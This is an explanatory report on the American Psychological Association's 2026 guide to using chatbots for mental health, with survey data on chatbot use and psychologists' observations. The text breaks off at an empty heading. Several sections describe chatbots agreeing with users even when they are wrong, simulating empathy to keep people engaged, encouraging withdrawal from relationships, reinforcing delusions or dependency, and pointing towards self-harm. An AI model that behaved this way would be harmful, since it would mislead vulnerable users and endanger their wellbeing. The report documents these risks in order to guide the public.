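# The American Psychological Association's 2026 recommendations on using chatbots for mental health

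## What did the American Psychological Association publish, and when?

In June 2026 the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body of psychologists in the United States, published *Guide to Navigating AI-Generated Advice Thoughtfully and Safely*, written for members of the public who ask AI chatbots about their mental health. The guide makes four main points. A chatbot may help someone organize their thoughts or prepare for an appointment, but it does not replace care from a trained professional. A person in crisis, such as someone with thoughts of suicide, needs human help at once and should not rely on a chatbot. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, even when the users are mistaken. Whatever people type goes to a company, which may store it, train later models on it or use it for marketing. *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*,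 by the international digital mental health network eMHIC, is a short summary in English, and TecnoAndroid's *Chatbot AI e salute mentale* (2026) is a longer one in Italian.

The APA released the guide together with a survey of 1,242 licensed US psychologists, who answered questions in April 2026 about their patients' use of chatbots.

### The APA's standing

The APA is a membership association. Its Council of Representatives acts as its legislature and has final authority over its policies, according to the American Psychological Association's *February 2026 Council Meeting Highlights*. The APA has no power over the companies that make chatbots, so it cannot fine them or order them to change a product. Users are not required to follow its guide. State boards, rather than the APA, license psychologists.

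The American Psychological Association's (APA) recommendations bind no one unless a legislature or regulator adopts them, though the wording can obscure this. *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025), the APA's earlier and longer document on the subject, repeatedly says under the heading "recommendations" that developers "must" do certain things. The APA acknowledges at the outset that many of these recommendations depend on substantial change by platforms, lawmakers and engineers. The APA does try to get them adopted. On 6 November 2025, Vaile Wright, who heads its office of health care innovation, presented *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* to an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices.

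The June 2026 guide comes from the American Psychological Association, not the American Psychiatric Association, which is a separate body. The psychiatric association's members are psychiatrists, who are medical doctors, and it publishes its own material on AI for them, such as *The Basics of Augmented Intelligence*. Infobae's *Inteligencia Artificial en salud mental* (2026) reported that the psychiatrists have a model for evaluating mental health apps, while the psychologists award digital badges to apps that meet their criteria. Because the two share initials and their work overlaps, a headline about "APA guidance" on AI could refer to either organisation.

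### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is the part of the product that the user sees. It runs on a large language model, a system that predicts text. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of writing. They repeatedly have it predict what comes next in a passage, compare the prediction with the actual text, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. The trained model can assign a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next in any text. When someone types a question, the software combines it with the conversation so far and instructions the company wrote in advance. The model calculates the probabilities, and the software picks a likely word or piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Companies also train their models further by rewarding some replies over others, which shapes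 both tone and content.

Several of the APA's warnings follow from this procedure. When someone asks a chatbot "am I depressed?", the reply is a plausible continuation of the conversation. It can be accurate and useful. But the November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, points out that a wrong answer can sound just as fluent and assured. The procedure also doesn't include an examination. A clinician draws on tone of voice, facial expression and medical history, whereas most chatbots, as the APA noted in 2025, work mainly from typed or spoken words. When a chatbot brings up something the user mentioned last week, which can make the user feel known, the software has usually stored that detail and put it back into the text from which the model predicts.

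### Three classes of product

The November 2025 advisory ("the 2025 advisory") sorts the products people use for emotional support into three classes. It classifies them by what the maker built and sells them for, and by whether they use generative AI, which composes new text or images. The table gives the regulatory status as the APA described it in 2025.

| Class | The APA's examples | Regulatory status |
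|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | ChatGPT, Character.AI | Unregulated; the makers do not claim to have developed them for mental health |
| Wellness apps that use generative AI | Sonia, Woebot | Outside the rules for medical devices, because they make no medical claims |
| Wellness apps without AI | Mindfulness apps, symptom trackers | No regulation for safety or efficacy; health care privacy laws do not apply |

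The table's classes are less precise than they appear. Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities, is in the same row as ChatGPT, which most people use for information or help with a task. Woebot is listed with the generative apps, although the APA notes that its maker describes it as rules-based, meaning it follows paths its designers set in advance. The middle row in fact groups chatbots built for well-being, whatever technology they use.

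A product's legal position depends largely on what its maker says about it. The FDA does not regulate an app sold for "stress" or "general wellness", but an app sold as a treatment for a disorder is a medical device, and its maker has to show that it works. Infobae, drawing on an article in the APA's magazine, reported that only a few products, known as digital therapeutics, are sold as treatments and must be shown to work in randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. The APA left digital therapeutics out of the 2025 advisory because they already have a regulator.

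None of this reflects how people use the products. ChatGPT is legally a general-purpose tool even when someone with severe depression confides in it every night. The APA treats this gap between stated purpose and actual use as the central regulatory problem. Users cannot avoid this problem by choosing an approved chatbot, because the GAO found that the FDA had not authorised any for mental health care as of November 2026. Two companies have advertised that their chatbots hold an FDA designation that allows faster review, but the designation does not guarantee approval.

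The 2026 guide is most relevant to the first class. Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, introduced it by talking about "generally accessible chatbots". He thinks these attract people who need support because the chatbots are always available and don't require insurance.

### From the first advisory to the guide

The APA came to the guide by way of two earlier documents, both from 2025.

In June of that year the APA issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Health Advisory on AI and Teens* gives its title as *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being*. WCW's *Talking to AI* reports that the APA asked developers to prioritize features that protect young people from exploitation, manipulation and the loss of real relationships. Linda Charmaraman, a WCW researcher, sat on the expert panel. The advisory already covered health information. According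 to The Learning Scientists' *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, the APA wanted AI systems either to get such information right or to warn users, explicitly and repeatedly, that it might be wrong. It also wanted them to remind teenagers to consult a real person, such as a school counsellor or a paediatrician.

The second document, the 2025 advisory, extended the subject to users of all ages. The APA announced it on 13 November 2025, a week after Wright's appearance before the FDA committee, in a release titled *Artificial intelligence, wellness apps alone cannot solve mental health crisis*. Fifteen outside experts advised on it. Most held university posts, and a few worked for companies, including the AI firms mpathic and Wayde AI. Wright was one of three staff members who led the work. The first of the advisory's eight recommendations is that people should not rely on chatbots or wellness apps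 for psychotherapy, though they may use them alongside treatment by a professional. The last is that enthusiasm for AI should not distract from repairing the mental health system. Under each recommendation, the APA assigns tasks to particular groups, such as clinicians, developers, lawmakers, researchers and the public.

The guide and the survey followed on 16 June 2026, the date epocrates' synopsis for clinicians, *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), gives for its APA source. The APA presented both in one release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, which describes the guide as new. Cohen (2026), a therapy practice owner writing in *Psychiatric Times*, cites the survey report as *Patients are bringing AI to therapy*. The APA has also published an article for clinicians, *Discussing AI use in therapy*, by Zara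 Abrams. The article draws on the survey, according to Sentio, an organisation whose research it also uses.

Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reported that an expert advisory group under Mitch Prinstein prepared the guide's advice. Prinstein is a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and senior science adviser to the APA. In November 2025 he was the APA's chief of psychology, and the 2025 advisory lists him among the staff consulted on it. The APA describes the panel's members as experts in digital mental health, clinical psychology and the well-being of young people.

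The guide was only partly new. The 2025 advisory already advised users to tell their clinician which tools they use, keep identifying details out of the conversation, look for ways to limit data sharing, and watch for signs of over-reliance, such as hiding their use from others. So epocrates is too generous in calling the guide the field's first attempt to give patients usable rules in place of blanket warnings. But readers of the advisory had to pick these points out of more than a dozen pages that were largely about other people's duties. The guide puts the user's part in one place. It also explains how to word a question so that the chatbot is less likely to simply agree, which the 2025 advisory did not cover.

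The two documents are also written with different readers in mind. In 2025 the APA accepted chatbots as an adjunct to "an ongoing therapeutic relationship", which assumes that the user has a therapist. Many people who now turn to chatbots do not. The guide is for anyone who is going to ask a chatbot anyway, and people who see no professional can follow much of its practical advice, such as asking for several options or for an opposing view. The APA still holds that AI is not a safe or effective replacement for a qualified provider.

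### The August date

The guide is often wrongly dated to August 2026, an error that goes back to two Italian websites. On 27 August, TecnoAndroid published a detailed account of the recommendations without mentioning when the APA had issued them. Within two days, Assodigitale published *Chatbot e salute mentale, l'American Psychological Association pubblica nuove raccomandazioni* (2026), whose headline calls the recommendations new. The article's text says only that they were "richiamate" (roughly "recalled" or "cited") on 27 August, and it lists TecnoAndroid among its sources. The August date therefore appears to be when TecnoAndroid wrote about the guide, rather than when the APA published it.

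The guide had been public for ten weeks when TecnoAndroid published on 27 August. On 17 June, Health Populi's *Most psychologists say their patients use AI for mental health support* (2026) directed readers to the APA's recommendations. The same day, Dolan (2026) reported in *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* that the APA had released guidelines for consumers along with its survey. The Mexican newspaper El Economista listed the main suggestions on 27 June in *¿La IA puede ser tu terapeuta?* (2026).

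In its June release, the APA advised people to limit their use of AI so that it does not interfere with sleep, hobbies, school, work or social interaction. TecnoAndroid's August article lists the same five items in the same order. Both also advise people to ask the chatbot for strategies backed by research and for other perspectives.

There is no sign that the APA revised or reissued the guide in August, though it remains possible that it did and that the Italian reports picked up the newer version. Neither Italian article mentions a revision, and no APA announcement of one has been found. The association's main event that month was its annual convention, *APA 2026*, held in Washington and online from 6 to 8 August. The September issue of its magazine carried *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026), a separate article on chatbots and delusional thinking that does not update the guide.

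The survey results were also reported as news nearly six months after the APA published them in June. *Psikolojik destekte yapay zeka tehlikesi!* (2026), which appeared in the Turkish daily Takvim on 5 December 2026, presented the same figures with new comments from a Turkish professor, Levent Eraslan.

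## What does the guide tell people to do and not to do?

The American Psychological Association's June release lists four of the guide's recommendations. Users should check any mental health or medical information from a chatbot with a health care practitioner, ask for strategies that match research-backed therapies, prompt the chatbot to challenge their thinking, and keep their use from crowding out the rest of life. The rest of the guide's content comes from other accounts. eMHIC gives the clearest list of accepted and rejected uses. TecnoAndroid covers the most items, but it is in Italian, so any English version of its wording is a translation of a translation. Scientific American confirms several points and adds interviews with Evans and Prinstein. Rula's *Addressing client AI use in therapy*, a help page for therapists, cites what appears to be the same document under another name, "Guide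 to Navigating AI in Behavioral Health".

The Italian articles mix the APA's advice with their own criticism of the companies. TecnoAndroid compares the arrival of chatbots to a snake left in a cage of mice, and says companies launched them without parental controls or any outside assessment by mental health professionals, adding basic safeguards only after tragedies and lawsuits. Assodigitale repeats this criticism directly after a sentence about what US psychologists warn of, so a reader could easily mistake it for the APA's view. Neither the APA's release nor eMHIC's summary includes these claims about the launch. The exact list of crisis signs, the advice to ask for several options and the rule on when to end a conversation appear only in the two Italian articles, and they rest on a single account because Assodigitale drew on TecnoAndroid.

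### Accepted and rejected uses

According to eMHIC, the APA accepts using chatbots to organise thoughts, explore evidence-based coping strategies, prepare for appointments and generate ideas to discuss with a clinician. Someone who has felt low for a month might describe changes in their sleep, appetite and mood, and ask for a one-page timeline to take to a doctor. If the chatbot gets a date wrong, the person can spot and fix the mistake, and the doctor will ask about the symptoms anyway.

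The APA advises against relying on AI to diagnose a condition, interpret a psychological assessment, make a significant life decision or provide support in a crisis. According to TecnoAndroid, the APA reasons that a diagnosis requires a thorough evaluation that covers the person's history, circumstances and experiences. Trouble concentrating can come from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), depression, anxiety or too little sleep, and a typed list of symptoms may fit all four. Similarly, a score on a memory test means little until a psychologist compares it with the scores of people of the same age and considers other possible influences, such as poor sleep. None of the accounts gives an example of a significant life decision, but leaving a marriage or resigning from a job would presumably count.

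The APA can accept one question about a subject and advise against another. "What should I tell my doctor about my trouble concentrating?" helps someone prepare for an appointment, while "Do I have ADHD?" asks for a diagnosis. In the uses the APA accepts, the chatbot only supplies material for a judgement that the person or their clinician still has to make, whereas a chatbot's diagnosis would replace that judgement.

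Coping strategies are harder to classify as recommended or discouraged. A person who asks a chatbot how to calm down before an exam and practises the breathing exercise it suggests every evening is relieving a symptom without a clinician. TecnoAndroid reports that AI should not be anyone's only resource for relieving symptoms. eMHIC describes AI as one tool among many, alongside trusted relationships and professional care. The other support can therefore include a friend or relative, which matters to people who have no therapist. Except in a crisis, the accounts don't mention how bad a symptom has to get, or how long it has to last, before a person should stop trying to manage it with a chatbot and see a professional.

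The rule for a crisis has no such gap. TecnoAndroid lists the situations in which a person needs human help immediately:

- thoughts of harming themselves or someone else
- urges to self-harm
- hearing or seeing things that other people do not
- intense, distressing beliefs that nobody else shares

In an emergency, the person should contact their doctor or the emergency number of the country they live in. Hearing voices and holding frightening beliefs that nobody else shares can be signs of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. The guide's wording of these items is practical because someone who is convinced that the neighbours are poisoning the water may still admit that nobody around them believes it and that it frightens them, even though they will not agree that it is a delusion.

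### What to know about the software

The APA also wants people to understand how chatbots behave before they use one. TecnoAndroid's account describes five traits. Chatbots tend to agree with the user. They keep the conversation going with warm, validating replies and do not step back or set limits. They sound sure even when they are wrong. They can seem to know the user because they bring up earlier details or copy the user's writing style. They also send what the user types to a company.

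The accounts differ on how strongly they describe chatbots' tendency to agree with users. TecnoAndroid says chatbots are designed to reinforce the user's view, while eMHIC says they are designed to give convincing replies and "often" reinforce what the user already thinks. eMHIC's version is safer because it allows for chatbots sometimes disagreeing and leaves open whether companies intended to make them agreeable or whether this was a by-product of training.

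Each trait is fairly easy to guard against on its own, but in real conversations they tend to appear together. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his colleagues are leaving him out on purpose. He might dismiss a reply that only agreed with his suspicion. He would find that harder if the reply also sounded certain, mentioned the argument he described last Tuesday and ended by asking what else they have done. Speaking to Scientific American, Prinstein used the phrase "false intimacy" to describe the closeness people feel when a chatbot mirrors the way they talk.

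### Habits for people who use chatbots anyway

The APA advises people to verify "any" mental health or medical information from a chatbot. TecnoAndroid adds that this applies even when the tone is reassuring and the chatbot cites legitimate sources. The point about sources is useful because a real study may not support the claim it is cited for. But most people won't check everything, and few would book an appointment to confirm a description of what a panic attack feels like. The advice makes most sense for information people plan to act on, for example by changing a dose or giving up a treatment.

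The advice also depends on having someone to ask. Sentio, summarising Abrams's article for clinicians, notes that uninsured adults are especially likely to turn to chatbots for mental health support, and that most do not follow up with a clinician. The APA's term "health care practitioner" helps a little because it covers more than psychologists. A family doctor or a nurse at a community clinic could check a claim about a symptom.

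The guide advises people who have a therapist to tell them about the chatbot. According to TecnoAndroid, the two can then see whether what the person is learning from it is consistent with the treatment. Wright gave a fuller reason two months before the guide came out, in Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026). Wright described a client with marital problems who turns to a chatbot to get needs met or to avoid a difficult conversation with the spouse. A therapist who knows this can help the client have that conversation safely and see what a chatbot cannot provide, while one who doesn't know might mistake fewer arguments at home for progress. Tom Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told Michigan Public that discussing chatbot use can also help therapists learn things a client might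 not otherwise volunteer.

Sentio's research found that most patients do not tell their clinician about using AI unless asked, sometimes out of shame but more often because they do not realize it matters. A line in a public guide can correct that oversight more easily than it can relieve shame. Abrams's article advises therapists to ask about AI when they first take a patient's details, to word the question so that such use sounds ordinary, and to invite patients to bring the chatbot's replies to sessions.

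The guide recommends that chatbot use not interfere with the rest of a person's life, but it doesn't set a limit in minutes. By that standard, twenty minutes with a chatbot would be fine after an evening with friends but might not be if it replaced a call to a friend. TecnoAndroid explains the concern by noting that many of these products are designed to keep people using them for as long as possible. A limit based on what chatbot use replaces suits people with very different lives, but it is easier to fudge than a fixed one because users have to notice what they are giving up.

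TecnoAndroid reports that chatbots simulate empathy and do not build human relationships, so treating one as a friend, a romantic partner or a main source of comfort carries risks. Users should be particularly wary if the replies suggest pulling away from the people in their lives. Scientific American reports the same warning. Prinstein linked it to money, since a company may profit from the user's conversations and data while its product strongly encourages the user to bond with it.

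The guide's firmest rule is that users should always end a conversation if the chatbot's advice points towards harm to themselves, other people or any living being. This rule protects people who begin with an ordinary question and get a dangerous answer. A separate rule covers people in crisis, who should not rely on a chatbot in the first place. The stopping rule can be hard to follow because harmful advice may not look harmful. For example, a suggestion to skip meals for a few days to "regain control" can pass for a self-discipline tip, particularly to someone who already wants to hear it.

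### Rewriting a question

The guide's most distinctive advice is about how to word questions. According to TecnoAndroid, it tells users to ask for research-backed strategies, such as evidence-based ways to worry less, and for several options instead of a single answer. It also tells them to ask for other perspectives, with wording like "what am I overlooking?", because a one-sided request will almost always produce agreement. Finally, users should check what their question assumes, since the chatbot tends to build on a premise without correcting it. Scientific American describes this last item as a warning about invisible assumptions.

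Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How do I cut off my sister, who is toxic?" The user has already assumed that the sister is toxic, a word that judges her without describing anything she did, and that ending contact is the right response. The chatbot only has to supply a method, and a helpful-sounding reply would probably offer a script for the final message and some encouragement. Letters to Strangers, a youth mental health organisation, gives a similar example in which a user asks for confirmation that they are better off completely alone. The chatbot agrees, saying the people in question were toxic, which reassures the user without examining the belief.

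To apply the guide's rules, the user would first replace the label with events, and turn the decision back into something still open. The requests for research, options and other views come after that. The result might read:

> My sister has criticised how I raise my children at our last three family dinners, and I came home upset each time. I am thinking about seeing less of her. What does research suggest helps adults who keep having conflict with a sibling? Give me several options, including some that keep us in touch, with the drawbacks of each. How might she describe those dinners? What am I overlooking?

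This version lets the chatbot suggest that the user talk to the sister beforehand, leave early, or rule out certain subjects. No contact is still an option. The user can also check the reply more easily, because a therapist can confirm or reject a claim about what research suggests.

Even after the rewriting, the chatbot has only one side of the story, so its account of the sister's view is a guess based on what the user chose to mention. If the user left out their own remarks at dinner, the chatbot can't take them into account. Replacing "toxic" with real events also gives a company more personal information, which is in tension with the guide's warning about data. The user can reduce the exposure by leaving out names and places, but the rewriting only helps if the events stay in.

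The problem is more serious when the premise is true. If the sister has been violent or has stolen from the user, asking for her perspective and for ways to stay in touch could produce advice that puts the user at risk or worsens the self-doubt that abuse often causes. The guide's prompts can help people who are too sure of their own view, but someone who already doubts that they are allowed to protect themselves needs a different conversation, preferably with a human.

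Cutting off a sister is arguably a significant life decision, which the APA advises people not to rely on AI to make. If so, even after asking a well-worded question, the user should not act on the chatbot's list of options alone, but can take it to a therapist or a trusted friend. The warning about withdrawal also applies here. A chatbot that suggests, unprompted, that a user drop their family gives clear reason for suspicion, but if the user asked how to do it, the same reply may show only that the chatbot followed the question.

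### What changed since the 2025 advisory

Both documents reject chatbots as a replacement for a professional. The advice around that position is where the two differ.

| Subject | The 2025 advisory's advice to users | The 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a professional | Do not rely on chatbots for psychotherapy; use them only alongside treatment | Do not use AI as a replacement; treat it as one tool among many |
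| Telling a clinician | Say which tools you use | Tell your therapist, and check that what you learn fits the treatment |
| Personal data | Keep identifying details out; look for ways to limit data sharing | Know that a company may store what you type, train models on it or use it for marketing |
| Over-reliance | Watch for signs such as hiding your use from others | Protect sleep, hobbies, school, work and social life; be wary if a chatbot suggests withdrawing from people |
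| Wording a question | No advice | Ask for research-backed strategies, several options and other perspectives; look for hidden premises |

On personal data, the guide is no more practical than the advisory, and a careful user would follow the advisory. The advisory gave users two things to do, while eMHIC, TecnoAndroid and Assodigitale report only that the guide tells users to know or keep in mind what may happen to their information.

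The APA's reasons for caution also shifted. The advisory urged caution largely because most products had no clinical purpose or regulatory approval, many had no adequate safety protocols, and some might lack scientific validation (American Psychological Association, 2025). Users cannot see these problems in a conversation or fix them. The guide concentrates on behaviour that users can spot, such as agreeing too readily, so it can pair many of its warnings with something to try.

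A drawback of that change is that it puts more of the work on the user. In 2025 the APA listed consumers' awareness as one of many things safety required, along with action by caregivers, educators, policymakers, developers and the platforms that host the tools. The guide is written only for users. Readers could also take instructions for using a chatbot as permission to use one. Someone who has learned to ask for "evidence-based" strategies may trust the answers more, although using the phrase does not guarantee that the answers reflect the evidence.

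Evans's comments suggest that the APA does not intend the guide to endorse using chatbots for mental health. In the June release, he said people must understand how chatbots work and think critically about their advice "before anyone relies on these tools for their mental health". He told Scientific American that he saw nothing on the market with the expertise and safety that mental health support requires.

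## How many people use chatbots this way, and what do psychologists see?

About one in ten American adults uses a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and nearly one in five people aged 12 to 21 has asked one for help when feeling low or stressed. The adult figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey by the non-partisan Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The figure for young people comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a *JAMA Pediatrics* study led by a researcher at RAND, a research organisation (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026).

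Another national survey, by the health policy research organization KFF (2026), found that 16% of adults had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a national survey by Pew, found that 12% of teenagers used chatbots for mental health.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted as use | Share |
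|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Ever using a chatbot for advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed" | 19.2% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, September to October 2025 | Ever using a chatbot to get emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Using chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% |
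| KFF | 1,343 adults, February to March 2026 | Seeking information or advice about mental health from AI in the past year | 16% |

### Why the estimates differ

The gap between Pew's 10% and KFF's 16% probably comes from the wording of their questions. They surveyed adults within two weeks of each other, so a change in behaviour can't explain it. Someone who asks a chatbot about the side effects of an antidepressant has sought information about mental health, but may not think of it as emotional support. KFF also asked people what they had used AI for. Only 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's figure. Slightly more had looked up symptoms (11%) or asked for coping skills (11%).

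In the JAMA Pediatrics study, the odds of use among 18- to 21-year-olds were 3.65 times those among 12- to 14-year-olds, after adjustment for other characteristics. Pew's teenage survey stopped at 17, so it left out the age group most likely to use chatbots this way. Adults under 30 are twice as likely as adults overall to get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. KFF, which asked a broader question, found 28% for the same age group.

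Pew also recruited its teenagers through their parents. Teenagers who know that a parent signed them up may be reluctant to report using chatbots this way, since many keep it private. In the JAMA Pediatrics study, 63% of the young users had told nobody about it. Pew's figure could therefore be too low, though nobody has measured by how much.

Pew's 10% figure for emotional support is a share of all adults, but only about half of adults use chatbots. Among those who do, the share is twice as high, at 20%, and 8% use them for companionship.

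The figure was much higher in a 2025 George Mason University survey cited by Scientific American, in which 54% of people said they used AI to manage stress, anxiety or mental health needs. Yet in February 2026 only 49% of adults told Pew they used a chatbot for anything. The university must have counted a wider range of tools or activities, or reached people unusually keen on AI, and its result is a poor guide to the whole population.

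*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, including understanding lab results and working out what is causing symptoms. None of the eight is specifically about mental health, so the figure doesn't measure how many people use chatbots for that purpose.

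All these surveys also depend on people recognising what they did as seeking support. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei describes a "relational drift" in which people start using a chatbot for work or errands and gradually begin telling it about their lives. Someone who opened ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet and ended up discussing a divorce might answer no to any of the four questions.

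### Is use among young people growing?

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that use had risen by more than 40% in a year, from 13.1% to 19.2%. Each survey had about a thousand people, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But the question may have changed between surveys. HealthDay's *13 Percent of U.S. Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI* (2025) described the earlier question as covering advice when "feeling sad, angry, or nervous". The later one added "stressed", which may account for some of the rise, since many teenagers who would not call themselves sad or nervous are stressed before an exam.

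The figures on frequency point the same way. In the earlier survey 65.5% of users sought advice monthly, against 42.8% who did so at least monthly in the later one. Multiplying each by the share of young people who used chatbots at all gives the share of all young people who were regular users:

- earlier survey: 13.1% × 65.5% = 8.6%
- later survey: 19.2% × 42.8% = 8.2%

If the two surveys counted monthly use in the same way, regular use hardly changed, and the growth came from people who had used chatbots this way only once or occasionally. Some may be new users, and others may have said yes because of the added word. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that only 5.8% of users seek advice daily or nearly every day, which works out to about 1% of everyone aged 12 to 21.

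McBain and colleagues estimate that 8.2 million young Americans, or 19.2%, have used a chatbot for mental health advice. Almost the same share, 19.8%, told RAND they had received counselling from a professional. The two groups overlap. Young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice, so many users are already in touch with the health system.

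### What the public thinks

In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support with three problems. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reported these answers:

| Problem | Help more | Hurt more | Unsure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
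| Depression | 17% | 36% | 33% | 14% |
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 27% | 14% |

In every row, more people expected harm than help, but they were not a majority. Adults 65 and over were the least certain, with 46% unsure about depression. Asian adults, whom Pew surveyed only in English, were the only racial or ethnic group to lean towards "help" on any of the three.

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support and also the most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people (49%, against 23% who said they help). The same age group split almost evenly on stress, with 32% saying chatbots hurt and 30% saying they help. A young person could reasonably think that chatbots hurt lonely people but help with stress, since needing to calm down before an interview is a smaller problem than having nobody else to talk to.

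People who have used chatbots for mental health rate them far better than the public does. In the JAMA Pediatrics study, 92% of young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 85% of KFF's adult users were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. Pew asked about "people who use them", which can lead respondents to think of others, perhaps someone in a news story, whereas users were judging their own experience. Users who disliked the first reply also have less reason to go back. RAND's researchers add that the high ratings may reflect how much chatbots flatter people. A rating given just after a comforting conversation is weak evidence that the advice was good.

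### The psychologists' survey

The American Psychological Association came at the subject from the other side, by asking therapists what they see. It ran its survey online from 9 to 26 April 2026 and invited a random sample of psychologists by email. It took the names from state licensing lists and its own membership database, epocrates reports, and everyone who took part held a doctorate and treated patients directly. In all, 1,242 people completed it. (A survey of "APA members" that appeared on 9 April is a different one. It covers psychiatrists and includes their own use of AI at work, as the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) explains.)

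Some 77% of the psychologists had patients who had talked to them about using AI for mental health. Smaller shares had patients who used it in particular ways:

- to diagnose themselves: 39%
- as an additional mental health professional: 35%
- for self-discipline, affirmations or reminders: 34%
- to assist with their treatment: 33%
- for fun: 33%
- for friendship: 22%
- for an intimate relationship: 13%

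The APA's figures on effects cover only psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots. Of these psychologists, 68% said that patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said that patients used a chatbot to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 36% reported patients developing some dependency on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. Dolan adds that a quarter described the communication between patient and chatbot as unhealthy.

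A small majority of the psychologists (54%) were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, while 93% were concerned about certain patients doing so. The two figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have held both views. The views are compatible, since a therapist might be happy for a patient with mild exam nerves to practise breathing exercises with a chatbot, but alarmed if a patient with paranoid beliefs used the same product.

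Of the psychologists surveyed, 97% said chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, and 89% said they may inadvertently encourage self-harm. In addition, 94% said today's chatbots cannot treat conditions with enough nuance. The words "may inadvertently" make the first two statements easy to accept, since a single case would make them true. Agreement with them shows that psychologists think these harms are possible, but doesn't measure how often they occur.

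Of the psychologists surveyed, 40% were optimistic that chatbots will be able to help patients when no professional is available, and 24% thought patients would one day prefer them to human therapists. The American Psychological Association takes the low 24% figure as a sign that psychologists are confident in the benefits of human relationships. That may be so, but the question was about what patients will prefer, and people do not always prefer what works best. Psychologists also earn their living from human therapy, so they have a stake in the answer as well as expertise.

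### Psychologists, not patients

The 77% is a share of psychologists, and it is easy to mistake for a share of patients. A psychologist counts towards it after hearing about AI from one patient or from twenty. Suppose that each psychologist sees 30 patients and that every patient has the same small chance, *p*, of mentioning that they use AI for mental health. The chance that a psychologist hears about it from at least one of them is

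1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰

If *p* is 4.8%, the result is 77%, so more than three-quarters of psychologists would have heard about the subject even if fewer than one patient in twenty brought it up. The real share of patients could be much higher, because some psychologists will have heard about it from many patients, and the caseload of 30 is only an assumption. Nobody can convert the 77% into a number of patients without knowing how many patients each psychologist was thinking of.

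The figures on effects also need correcting, because they cover only psychologists who had patients in ongoing conversations with chatbots. If half of all the psychologists surveyed had such patients, the 36% who saw dependency would be 18% of the full sample. Scientific American correctly attributed the figure to psychologists whose patients use AI for therapy or companionship.

Health Populi, a health care blog, misreported the APA's findings in two ways. It said a third of clinicians "are concerned about" patients becoming dependent, when these psychologists had actually observed it. It also gave the figures for fun, friendship and intimate relationships as shares of the 35% whose patients use AI as an addition to treatment. That would mean fewer than 5% of psychologists (13% of 35%) have a patient in an intimate relationship with a chatbot, but the APA's figure is 13% of psychologists.

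The 15% is also hard to interpret because "distorted thinking or delusions" combines two very different things in one answer. Therapists use "distorted thinking" for everyday errors such as "I failed one test, so I'm worthless", which are common in depression, whereas a delusion can be a sign of psychosis. The result doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause either, since people often see a psychologist because their thinking already troubles them.

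### Who answered

The APA's release says that it invited "more than 22,000" psychologists and that 6.3% completed the survey, but 1,242 completed surveys out of 22,000 is 5.6%. According to Dolan's account of the methodology, the APA emailed 22,455 people, then removed bounced addresses and duplicate entries. That left 19,727 people, of whom 1,242 is 6.3%. Removing those entries is reasonable, because someone who never received the email could not reply.

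About 94% of the psychologists who could have answered did not, despite up to five reminders. Choosing whom to invite at random doesn't prevent bias in who responds, and psychologists whose patients talk about chatbots had more reason to fill in a questionnaire on the subject. In a hypothetical case where only half of the non-respondents had such patients, the true figure would be about 52%, not the survey's 77%.

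The effect on the opinion results is harder to guess, because enthusiasts and worried critics both had a motive to reply. The mix of respondents matters because, as Dolan reports, psychologists who often used AI themselves were more optimistic, and those who had earned their doctorates within the last ten years were less likely to think the tools could be safe in clinical work. Still, a modest change in who replied would not reduce a 97% majority to a minority.

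A survey with a low response rate can still be useful. Pew's February survey had a cumulative response rate of only 3%, counting everyone who had declined to join its panel or dropped out. But the panellists had signed up for surveys on many subjects, and 87% of those invited to this one took part, so interest in chatbots had little influence on who answered. Pew also weights its results to match the adult population.

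### People without a therapist

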